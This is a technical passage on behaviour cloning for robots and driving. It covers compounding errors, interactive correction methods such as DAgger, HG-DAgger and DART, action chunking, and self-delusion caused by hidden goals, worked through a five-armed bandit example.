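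A deviation dies away only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be between −2.25 and −0.25 in one system and between −0.06 and 1.94 in the other, so no single value works for both. The demonstrator responds according to which system it is in, but the clone has to respond without that information. Even the best compromise increases the size of the deviation by a factor of about 1.09 per step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to nearly 0.9 after 50 steps.

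Both systems settle by themselves if no action is taken. In one of them, this depends on a link between the lengthwise and sideways motion, which the demonstrator's recorded actions cancel. By copying those actions faithfully, the clone removes what would have kept the system stable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, treat stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability, and point out that a robust demonstrator does not solve the problem. The demonstrator can recover from a bounded disturbance, but a clone that destabilises the system causes disturbances that keep growing.

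For systems that may be unstable without a driver, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a worse lower bound, proportional to 2ᴴ εₙ, again up to a ceiling. It applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including those that return policies with memory or elaborate randomness. The factor 2ᴴ passes a million at 20 steps. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, a mild requirement for a robot. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives the same factor for memoryless clones in another setting.

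In stable systems, a clone can avoid this error growth by following a less simple rule. Suppose a deviation x becomes either 2x + u or −2x + u, where u is the clone's action and the clone doesn't know which case applies. If it plays −2x at one step and +2x at the next, it cancels the deviation within two steps in either case, though the deviation may quadruple first. No smooth, memoryless rule with a single fixed response can do this.

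Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their hard stable system, with 8,192 demonstrations and rollouts of up to 32 steps. As training went on, the regression clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because the system damped their effects. Diffusion policies, which sample actions from a learned distribution, did better than the regression clone, and executing several predicted actions at a time helped further.

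Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by the need to represent several valid actions, but the demonstrator in that simulation was deterministic and had only one right action in every state. A diffusion policy's success on human data is therefore weak evidence that the humans disagreed.

The lower bounds also depend on the demonstrations being narrow. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning keeps the rollout error within a multiple of the training error that grows only linearly with the horizon, provided that the demonstrated states are spread widely enough, the demonstrator stabilises the system, and its policy and the clone's are both smooth. This holds even for systems that would be unstable without control. For example, drivers who wander about the lane show what to do when off-centre, and smoothness means that similar actions work at nearby positions.

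Rounding the steering angle to the nearest degree allows the use of the more favourable theory for discrete actions, but it adds an error that extra demonstrations do not remove. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the probabilities of the rounded actions change smoothly with the state. A deterministic driver violates the strictest version of this smoothness condition because the rounded angle jumps from one degree to the next at some point.

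All the lower bounds concern worst cases. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues cloned has continuous actions too, and its regret stayed flat up to 500 steps. A small error on held-out frames often remains small on the road, but an engineer can't assume that it will.

### How conflict and drift combine

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the averaging of distinct strategies and the shift caused by the policy's own actions as separate sources of error. The two tend to occur together in a rollout.

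Suppose a drive has 100 steps with a junction halfway, where half the drivers turn left and half turn right. The clone is perfect everywhere else, but at the junction it outputs the conditional mean and heads for the wall opposite. Its error rate is 0.01, the same as in the earlier example, where errors fell at random and 37 per cent of runs had none. Because the error now occurs at the junction in every run, a clone that cannot recover loses about 50 steps per run, compared with an average of 37 in the earlier example.

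Drift can help a clone that averages get round the fallen branch. As on the approach to a junction, a small offset to one side can lead the clone to steer further that way until it joins one of the two streams of cars. Suppose the streams run at −1 and +1, and the offset grows by 20 per cent per step. This is the same exponential growth as before, but here it helps because it carries the car towards a side that some drivers chose. However, the car may get there too late. With an offset of 0.1, which chance typically leaves after 100 drives, the car joins a stream after 13 steps. With the 0.01 left after 10,000 drives, it needs 26. If the branch is 20 steps ahead, the clone trained on 100 drives gets round it, while the one trained on 10,000 hits it.

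Sampling one of the demonstrated actions avoids the head-on course that averaging them produces, but mixing sensible actions from different drivers can still lead to a new situation. A hurried driver who is close to the lights when they turn amber keeps going, and the car's speed gets it across in time. A cautious driver approaches slowly and stops. A clone that samples the slow approach and then the decision to keep going enters the junction on red. No driver in the log was ever in that position at that moment, but if the clone's input leaves out speed, each of its actions was common in the log for the view in front of it.

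Drift can in turn create conflict between objectives. In the usual account of covariate shift, small errors take the clone into states that no demonstrator visited. When the demonstrators had several goals, errors can also take it into states recorded by demonstrators who were pursuing a different goal. A clone approaching a left turn that drifts half a metre to the right may reach states recorded from drivers who were turning right, and it will copy them competently. Because its observations still resemble the training data, a monitor that detects unfamiliar observations will not flag that the car is going to the wrong destination.

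Drivers with different aims and habits cover more of the road than one careful driver does, which should help against drift unless the frames near the verge all come from people who were pulling over to park. From those frames, a clone would learn to continue towards the kerb instead of getting back into the lane.

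## Corrective demonstrations and longer action sequences

That log lacks frames of a driver near the verge steering back into the lane. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") collects such frames during the clone's own drives.

### Labelling the clone's own drives

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start with ordinary cloning from recorded drives. The clone then drives, and the demonstrator labels each frame it reaches with the action he would have taken. The engineer adds these labelled frames to the log, retrains on the whole log and lets the new clone drive. After several rounds, she keeps the clone that does best in validation. In early rounds, the demonstrator can take control at each step with some probability, so that a poor first clone doesn't spend its whole run off the road.

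One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human player giving the labels. Under plain cloning, training on more laps did not reduce falls, because the player's laps were all much alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 frames per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. In Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator, the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its log contained no examples of getting unstuck.

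The guarantee comes from imagining a handover. Suppose the clone drives for the first t steps and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the clone's action at that step differs from the demonstrator's. The change then costs at most μ, the recoverability parameter introduced earlier. It takes H such moves to shift the handover from the start of the run to the end. If the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a share ε of the frames that the clone itself reaches, then

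J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε.

With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 2, the clone loses at most 2 steps' worth of reward, compared with at most 100 under the quadratic bound. The two bounds are nearly equal when μ is close to H.

The engineer still has to find a clone with a low error rate on its own frames. Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy she could fit to all the labels from N rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that if the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one clear minimum) and N is roughly proportional to μH, at least one of the N clones has an error rate close to ε_N on its own frames. That clone loses at most μHε_N plus a constant. *Physical AI* notes that this guarantee is useful only if a low loss is achievable at the states the clone visits.

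Labels that serve different goals prevent ε_N from approaching zero. Suppose equal numbers of labels come from drivers bound for two destinations, and nobody records which is which. In the frames where the destination matters, any policy that doesn't receive the destination as input will disagree with half the labels. If 10 of the 300 frames in a drive are like this, ε_N cannot fall below 1/60, and the bound cannot fall below 5μ, however many rounds the engineer runs.

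At the fallen branch, the outcome depends on why the drivers differ. A regression clone that heads for the branch produces frames from the middle of the road, and if half of these are labelled left and half right, the retrained clone heads for the branch again. But a driver who usually passes on the right out of habit will probably choose "left" if the car is already half a metre left of centre. Such labels teach the clone to steer further towards whichever side of the middle it is already on, so DAgger may settle a difference in style without extra information. It can't do this at the junction, where a driver bound for the shops chooses "right" from any position. The clone also has no destination when it drives, so the labeller has to imagine one, and may not imagine the same one throughout.

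### When a person takes over

DAgger's labelling is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers need to feel the effect of their steering to steer well. In DAgger, the labeller turns a wheel that has no effect or works only part of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls and can cause overcorrection. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the clone drives until the person judges the car to be unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the frames from these recoveries enter the log.

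Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each method started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 labels, and added roughly 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger, whose clones became erratic in the later rounds. The researchers then used a real car with simulated obstacles and compared the first 5,000 samples from each method. The plain clone collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger clone collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger clone did neither. Those counts are too small to distinguish the two interactive methods.

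Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that letting people keep control for as long as they like has a drawback, because the corrections then cover states further from those the clone would have reached. Constant supervision is also tiring, so later methods have the robot request help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several separately trained policies disagree about the action or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

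Disagreement among policies is a poor way to detect conflicting goals. With enough pooled data, several regression networks will all output the same average at the fallen branch, which steers the robot into it. The estimated chance of completing the task may still trigger a request for help. A gate that uses the spread of a single policy's output can instead request help indefinitely. At a junction where half the drivers turn each way, the robot keeps requesting help because the spread stays large however many labels people add.

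### Corrections from people with different goals

When supervisors take over because the car seems unsafe, each applies their own standard. Suppose a cautious supervisor takes over whenever the car passes the branch at more than 20 miles per hour, and an impatient one whenever it passes at less than 25, so no speed satisfies both. The cautious supervisor corrects to 10 and the impatient one to 30, and over the same stretch of road the slower correction produces three times as many frames. After equal numbers of interventions, a regression clone learns to pass at the average speed across frames, (3 × 10 + 30)/4 = 15 miles per hour. The impatient supervisor then intervenes more often, which raises the clone's speed until the cautious one starts intervening again. If the cautious supervisor instead tolerated speeds up to 25 and the impatient one speeds down to 20, the interventions could stop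 once the clone settled between 20 and 25.

Almost no studies have directly tested corrective demonstrations from experts with different objectives. The survey *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most of the literature uses a single expert. It lists MEGA-DAgger, a DAgger variant for several imperfect experts, but imperfect experts may all have the same objective. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) studies a large fleet of robots that call on a few remote supervisors, and models all the supervisors as following one policy.

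*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) allows experts to differ. At each query, every expert gives a label, and a fixed rule combines the labels, for example by majority vote among the experts who are confident in that state. The motivating example has three drivers, one skilled on motorways, one in cities and one off road. Such a vote suits differences in skill, because the off-road driver is presumably unsure in town. It is less suitable when drivers have different destinations, because they can all be confident at the same junction, and the vote then sends everyone towards the most popular destination.

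The closest experiment is in *IIFL* (2023), where 10 programs supervised 100 simulated robot arms. In a cube-stacking task, the supervisors formed four groups, each grasping the cube by a different face. An implicit policy, which scores candidate actions and picks a high-scoring one, completed more tasks than the baselines and gave a better return on the supervisors' effort. However, the policy was frozen while the supervisors intervened in this task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from their conflicting corrections. All four groups were also building the same stack of cubes, so they differed in style rather than objective.

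Storing each correction with its goal removes the contradiction between corrections made for different goals. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot that is uncertain shows the teacher its planned action, such as where it will pick up an object. The teacher can approve the plan or demonstrate a better one. If the plan is wrong for the current instruction but right for another, the teacher can also name the other instruction, which makes the plan a valid demonstration for that goal. For example, if the robot is told to fetch the soup but plans to pick up the mustard, the teacher can relabel the plan as a demonstration of fetching the mustard.

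Luijkx and colleagues trained ten simulated agents per setting, with 300 interactive demonstrations each. Their method performed as well as or better than the other DAgger variants on every task, with fewer new demonstrations from the teacher. The gains were clear on objects that the training instructions never mentioned, because the agents had sometimes picked those up by mistake and the teacher had relabelled the result. The experiments did not test conflicts between teachers with different aims. It is also easier to specify a destination or an object in an instruction than to specify how much risk to accept on the way.

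### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) obtains corrections without letting the clone drive. While the demonstrator drives, a computer adds random disturbances to the steering. The car drifts and the driver brings it back, and the log pairs each frame with the action the driver intended.

The disturbances should resemble the clone's errors. DART therefore trains a clone on the first drives and compares its actions with the driver's. It then gives the noise the covariance of the differences, scaled to the error expected from the final clone. When the only action is a steering angle, the covariance is the clone's mean squared error.

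In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance. In the most complex task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 per cent less than the demonstrator. Four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per policy, the success rate was 49 per cent for plain cloning and 79 per cent with DART. Doubling the noise target lowered DART's success rate to 72 per cent, possibly because the disturbances had become too strong for the demonstrators.

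This way of setting the noise fails when drivers have different goals, because it counts their disagreement as error. Suppose the clone is typically off by 0.02 of a full turn of the wheel, but in the 10 frames out of 300 near the branch, it averages the drivers' choices and is off by a full turn. The mean squared error is then about 0.034, so the noise is given a standard deviation of 0.18, nine times what ordinary driving needs.

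Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the noise does not have to be fitted to the clone. They record half the runs undisturbed and half with random noise of a fixed size σ, storing the demonstrator's intended actions in both. If the demonstrator stabilises the system and everything involved is smooth, the squared error in a rollout is at most a constant times H/σ² times the squared error on this mixed dataset. This bound grows linearly with the horizon H even for systems that are unstable without control, where the lower bounds rule this out for any method that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations.

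Undirected noise is enough because a system drifts furthest in the directions where disturbances grow fastest, so most of the recorded corrections address the most dangerous deviations. The undisturbed half of the runs matters because noise also shifts the average path, and a clone trained only on disturbed runs would learn the ideal path imperfectly. On a simulated two-legged runner, collecting data once in this way worked about as well as DAgger and DART. Storing the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones made performance collapse at high noise. Zhang and colleagues concede that random disturbances may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots.

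In Wang and Kantor's method, the demonstrator takes over as in HG-DAgger but doesn't have to deal with disturbances, because software later perturbs the recorded states and computes actions that lead back to the recorded path. They set the size of these perturbations by estimating the policy's error in simulation. The policy is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise from a random starting point. Wang and Kantor add some noise to the demonstrator's recorded action and have the policy remove it, which gives an action between the demonstrator's and the policy's own. They measure the drift at 13 different blends of the two and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

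Wang and Kantor discard blended runs that diverge from the demonstrator's path, which partly addresses the problem of several valid actions. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle on the right and the policy prefers the left, the distance between their paths would look like a huge error, even though both routes are valid.

The first test used a simulated planar arm with three links, moving among obstacles. The plain clone succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs. HG-DAgger reached 79.9 per cent after one round of corrections and 87.3 after five, while calibrated noise reached 82.0 and 89.3. Calibrated noise matched the best fixed noise level without a search for it. Larger perturbations worked best in the first round and smaller ones by the fourth. In a more realistic simulation with camera images, one round of HG-DAgger left success at about 57 per cent, and calibrated noise raised it to about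 69, though with a standard error of four points. Throughout, a planning program with a fixed preference among paths gave the corrections in place of a human, so they did not conflict.

When demonstrators have conflicting goals, noise injection can create conflicts that the original log did not have, and calibration can't prevent this. Noise injection protects against drift by widening the range of positions recorded around each driver's path. If half the drivers are in the left-hand lane to turn left and half are in the right-hand lane to turn right, each driver's goal can be identified from position alone. But if the noise is large enough, the two ranges overlap, and the log then contains frames from between the lanes where some drivers steer left and others right.

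### Training for stable errors

Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, leave the data alone and change the loss. Let x be the robot's state, y the state of its surroundings, and z the difference between the current situation and a demonstrated one. Close to the demonstrations, z changes approximately according to

ż = Az,

where ż is its rate of change. The matrix A combines the robot's dynamics, those of its surroundings, and how sharply the policy's output changes with x and y. Deviations die away if all the eigenvalues of A, which determine how fast z grows or shrinks in different directions, have negative real parts. The loss for a demonstrated action a is therefore

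‖a − π(x, y)‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ),

where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the engineer has no model of the surroundings, she can compute only the part of A that governs the robot's own state. The penalty then covers the eigenvalues of the robot's response to its own deviations, plus the size of its response to changes in its surroundings.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that stability can conflict with performance. For example, an air hockey robot arm that ignored the puck would be very stable. Ten people each controlled such an arm for about two and a half minutes. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, the penalty increased the number of consecutive hits. With 1,200 seconds of data pooled from all ten people, cloning with and without the penalty performed about equally well. Pooling did no visible harm, but the larger dataset could have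 masked some, and everyone had the same objective of hitting the puck against the wall.

When demonstrators have different goals, some deviations need to grow. Drivers who pass the branch on either side start from nearly the same position, so to follow either group, a clone has to turn a small offset into a large one. The stability penalty discourages this before the paths separate. It therefore makes a clone that averages the two groups less likely to drift to one side in time to miss the branch.

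If y includes the goal as well as the surroundings, making the policy respond less to y could also weaken its response to the goal. In one of the simulations, the policy had to move a point to a randomly placed target shown only in a small image. Stable-BC still finished closer to the target than plain cloning, so a moderate penalty need not stop the policy from responding to its goal.

### Executing several actions before looking again

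An *action chunk* is a sequence of future actions that the policy predicts from one observation and the robot executes before the policy uses a new one. The robot gives up feedback during the chunk, but this can help if errors grow because of the policy's reactions, since the policy reacts less often.

Suppose a deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step if nobody reacts to it. The clone has learned a slightly wrong reaction that adds back 0.3 of the deviation, so if it reacts at every step the deviation grows by 10 per cent each time. To predict a chunk, the clone also needs an implicit forecast of how the deviation will develop. Say it wrongly expects the deviation to halve at each step. Its planned reactions are then 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, times the deviation it saw at the start. Over a chunk of k steps, the deviation changes by a factor of

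2 × 0.8ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ.

A deviation is multiplied by 1.1 over a chunk of one step, 1.03 over two steps, 0.90 over three and 0.33 over eight. After 48 steps, a deviation of 0.01 has grown to nearly 1 in the clone that reacts at every step, but has almost disappeared in the clone that uses chunks of eight. Within a chunk, the clone doesn't react to the effects of its own wrong reaction, so the system's natural damping can shrink the deviation.

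Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. They require that the system be stable without feedback, in the sense that for any two runs with states x and x′ and actions a and a′,

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₛ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ˢ ‖aₛ − a′ₛ‖,

with C a constant and ρ below 1. In other words, the effects of a different start or a different action fade exponentially. The clone must also be stable under its own implicit forecast, though the forecast need not be accurate, and its output must not change too abruptly with the state. Once the chunks exceed a certain length, the squared rollout error is then at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so short chunks may be enough. The robot has to execute the chunk, however. Predicting eight actions, executing one and predicting again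 leaves the policy exposed to the same exponential growth as before.

Experiments on a simulated tool-hanging task are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 runs by a deterministic demonstrator, with the full state as input, so neither conflicting goals nor hidden information could explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. The policy commanded target positions for the arm, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, which makes the system stable without feedback from the policy. The two-legged runner has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

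Executing actions in chunks slows reactions to unexpected events. If a disturbance grows by 20 per cent per step when nobody corrects it, one that strikes during the first action of an eight-step chunk is about 3.6 times as large by the end. At ten frames a second, eight steps take 0.8 seconds, so a car at 30 miles per hour could travel nearly 11 metres before responding to a cyclist emerging from behind a hedge. Chunks also waste brief corrections. Wang and Kantor discard any intervention shorter than a chunk because it doesn't supply a full sequence to learn from.

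When demonstrators pursue several goals, a policy that predicts actions in chunks follows one plan for the length of each chunk, provided that it samples whole sequences instead of averaging them. In the earlier example, the demonstrator repeats one choice for 25 steps and ends 25 units from the start. A clone that chooses at every step typically ends about 5 units away, while a clone with chunks of five makes only five choices and typically ends about 11 units away.

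At the end of a chunk, the policy chooses again from what it can see. If the first chunk has taken the car well to the left of the branch, the policy is likely to continue left. If the car has barely moved, the next chunk may go right. Chunks do not help the policy imitate a driver who hurries over the bridge and is still in a hurry at the amber light several minutes later. To keep to a plan for that long, the policy needs some record of which plan it was following, and its own past actions are the most readily available one.

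## Guessing the goal from one's own past actions

A policy that receives the whole run so far can distinguish goals that look alike in any single frame. In the earlier example with five places where a driver can hurry or hold back, hurrying over the narrow bridge predicts that the same driver will hurry at the amber light. A clone trained on histories learns this pattern from the log, and the prediction is correct for the drivers.

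When the clone drives, it picks its first action at random because it has no evidence yet about which goal to pursue. That action then enters its history, and the policy treats it as evidence of a driver's goal, as if a driver had chosen it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term *self-delusion* for a model treating its own actions as evidence about the world.

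The smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the demonstrator's choices, but not told where the prize is, opens a box at random. Because every box the demonstrator opened contained a prize, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is ½.

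### The conditional and interventional policies

Let θ be a latent variable, something the demonstrator knows and the log omits, such as a goal, and suppose it stays fixed during a run. Let h be the history of states s and actions a up to step t, and π_E the demonstrator's policy. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, write the policy that ordinary cloning learns from histories as

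π_cond(aₜ | h) = Σ_θ p_cond(θ | h) π_E(aₜ | sₜ, θ),

p_cond(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ) π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ),

where the product runs over the past steps. This is the *conditional policy*. It forms a belief about θ and mixes the demonstrator's behaviour for each value of θ accordingly. Each past step changes the belief through two factors: how probable the next state was if θ is true, and how probable it was that a demonstrator who knew θ would act that way.

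Both factors are sound evidence about a demonstrator. In a rollout the second one is worthless, since the clone chose its actions without knowing θ. Dropping it gives the *interventional policy*, which mixes the demonstrator's behaviour in the same way but with the belief

p_int(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ).

The interventional policy takes its name from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable from outside. Seeing a driver brake for no visible reason suggests that there is a siren, but pressing the brake yourself does not. What happens after you press it can still be informative, and the interventional policy uses that evidence.

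The conditional policy exactly minimises log-loss on the demonstrators' histories, so training on more demonstrations or using a better network only brings the clone closer to that policy.

### The five-armed bandit

Vuorio and colleagues work through an example from Ortega and colleagues in which the demonstrator plays a five-armed *bandit*, a gambling machine with several arms to pull. One arm is good and pays out with probability 3/4, while each of the others pays out with probability 1/4. The demonstrator knows which arm is good, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The clone's input includes the pulls and payouts but not which arm is good.

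Suppose the clone first pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. Under the conditional policy, the weight on arm 3 being good is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.03, and the weight on each other arm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.015. The weights total 0.09, so the probability that arm 3 is good is 0.03/0.09 = 1/3. The interventional policy omits the factors 0.6 and 0.1, which makes the probability 1/13.

| Probability of being the good arm | Arm 3 | Each other arm |
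|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional policy, after a failed pull of arm 3 | 33% | 17% |
| Interventional policy, after a failed pull of arm 3 | 8% | 23% |

A failure has made the naive clone more confident in the arm that failed, because each pull multiplies the odds on that arm against any other by 6, while a failure divides them by only 3. Five failures in a row on arm 3 would raise the clone's belief in that arm to 89 per cent.

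The error can also sustain itself. Suppose the clone is already almost certain of a wrong arm, so it pulls that arm 60 per cent of the time and the good one 10 per cent. The logarithm of the odds on the wrong arm against the good one then changes on average, per pull, by

(0.6 − 0.1) ln 6 − (0.6 + 0.1) × ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.51.

The first term is the false evidence from the clone's own pulls, and the second is the true evidence from the payouts. The false evidence is larger, so the wrong belief grows stronger. If the demonstrator had pulled the good arm only 40 per cent of the time and each other arm 15 per cent, the sum would be about −0.06 and the wrong belief would eventually fade. The sum changes sign when the demonstrator pulls the good arm about 43 per cent of the time.

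Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found sharp transitions of this kind when they varied the bandit's probabilities. On one side of the transition, the clone matched the demonstrator after 2,000 pulls, but on the other it could keep pulling its first arm indefinitely, and that arm was the good one in a fifth of runs. Demonstrators who made more mistakes were easier to clone because their actions carried less information that could mislead the clone.

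Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each policy. In one run, the conditional policy pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five payouts, although arm 1 was the good arm. In another, it happened to settle on the good arm. The interventional policy explored more at first, and in all three of its runs it pulled the good arm almost every time in the last five pulls.

A trained network behaves as the formulas predict. Vuorio and colleagues trained a network with memory on the bandit, generating new demonstrations for every update so that data never ran short. The network closely reproduced the conditional policy, and in its own runs it chose the good arm much less often than the demonstrator did. Swamy and colleagues saw the same pattern with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the demonstrator. Giving the policy its last five steps as input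 made cloning perform worse on average, but did not sharply worsen the performance of DAgger, which trains on the clone's own runs.

### When the first action can be a commitment

Self-delusion occurs only if θ is fixed before the clone acts. Ortega and colleagues note that if opening a box determined where the prize was, a belief about its location conditioned on that choice would be correct.

When the clone is free to choose its goal and either driving style is acceptable at the five places, memory lets it pick a style at random at the bridge and keep to it. The conditional policy does this, hurrying throughout with probability ½ and holding back throughout with probability ½. By comparison, the memoryless clone drove consistently in only one run out of sixteen. The conditional policy reproduces the drivers' distribution of whole runs exactly, because it draws each action from the log's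 distribution given the history, and the road responds to the clone as it did to the drivers.

The interventional policy does badly in this case. Nothing on the road depends on whether the driver is in a hurry, so p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ) is the same for every θ and cancels out. What remains is

p_int(θ | h) = p(θ),

at every step of every run. The policy tosses a new coin at each place and is back to one consistent run in sixteen.

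The same cancellation is a problem when somebody else has fixed the goal. Suppose a passenger wants to go either home or to work but hasn't said which. The streets look the same in both cases. When a goal affects only the demonstrator's actions, the clone can't learn it from the environment, however long it drives. A clone that commits at the first junction will at least complete a sensible route, and half the time it will be the right one. But the clone will be wrongly certain of the goal, which matters if new evidence arrives.

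Suppose the taxi drivers in the log take the turn that suits the destination at 90 per cent of junctions, and a passenger is ten times as likely to object on the wrong route as on the right one. After three turns towards work, the naive clone's odds are 9³ = 729 to 1 in favour of work over home. An objection lowers them to 73 to 1, so the clone keeps driving towards work. The correct odds were even before the objection and are 10 to 1 in favour of home after it.

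The most dangerous case is when a fact about the world is hidden from the clone. Vuorio and colleagues describe drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, which a car's camera can't see. In the recorded data, fast driving was a sign of a dry road, so a clone that is driving fast could infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

One log may contain every kind of hidden variable θ: the habit of passing a branch on the left, the destination and the forecast. Training with log-loss doesn't distinguish between them. Ortega and colleagues stress that you need to know the causal structure to work out the effect of an intervention, so the engineer has to specify which hidden variables the clone may choose for itself.

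Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a formal test based on a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which. For a single decision, the diagram guarantees that a clone can match the demonstrator's reward if and only if, once some set of the clone's inputs is known, the demonstrator's action is related to the reward only through what the action causes. A hidden habit passes the test because it affects the reward only through the action, but a passenger's hidden destination fails because it also affects how good the result is.

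Cloning can fail, for example, when it learns from a log of motorway driving filmed by drones, which does not show the tail lights of the car in front. In a simplified version, the demonstrator sees the tail light, always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1 each time. A clone that perfectly matches how often the demonstrator makes each choice, given what the drone can see, earns 0.5 on average.

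### Copying the previous action

Cloned policies that take a history as input also repeat their own actions for a simpler reason that involves no hidden goal. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in every frame except the one where the driver releases the brake, so it scores very well on the logged data but never moves off in a rollout. They call this the *copycat problem* and expect it when successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the history.

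To detect it, Wen and colleagues measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots they tested, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.018 for the clone's actions and 0.693 for the demonstrator's. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

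Swamy and colleagues treat copying and self-delusion as one "latching" effect, but a better fit to the log can correct only the copying error. The copycat clone gets the logged action wrong when the light changes, and a policy that fitted the log perfectly would not. The conditional policy, which shows self-delusion, already fits the log perfectly. Ortega and colleagues make a similar distinction. In the ordinary case, a student who can predict the demonstrator's actions exactly has less to gain from DAgger. With a latent variable, the bias remains however expressive the model and however large the dataset.

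Remedies for copying therefore change how the network is trained. Wen and colleagues add a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the next action, so the policy loses only information about the previous action that the next action does not contain. This improved performance on a range of tasks. A cruder method, which *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) attributes to Bansal and colleagues, hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

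Newer policies can have the opposite fault of relying too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found on three simulated tasks that regression policies depended on their previous actions more than the demonstrators did, while diffusion policies depended on them far less. Their remedy trains the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones. The robot can also sample several candidate sequences and execute the one whose predicted past actions best match those it has just taken. On average, the method tripled the success rate of diffusion policies with long histories. It strengthens the policy's commitment to one strategy, which suits data where operators used different strategies for the same task, but it would presumably also strengthen self-delusion if the goal were fixed from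 outside.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a long history does in practice. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the harm to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot had to type a seven-digit password and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network explicitly to track that number improved its count on new demonstrations. But in the robot's own runs, the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and task success fell from 56 to 19 per cent. Giving the policy only a few key frames, such as the moments when a button went down, worked better.

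In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories were less fragile than earlier work had suggested, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. Two of their tasks required a robot to return an object to its starting place. Policies with long histories that could handle the object usually returned it to the right place. But the early camera frames show that place, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from its own actions, and success on these tasks provides little evidence about whether policies can infer hidden goals.

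### Asking, exploring and learning a reward

Removing self-delusion requires training histories that contain actions the clone took without knowing θ. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the clone acts, its action enters the history, and a demonstrator who knows θ then says what the right action would have been. The loss uses the demonstrator's answer. When the clone's first pull is of arm 3 and fails, arm 3 is the good one in only 8 per cent of cases, and the demonstrator's answers reflect this. The policy that minimises log-loss is now the interventional policy.

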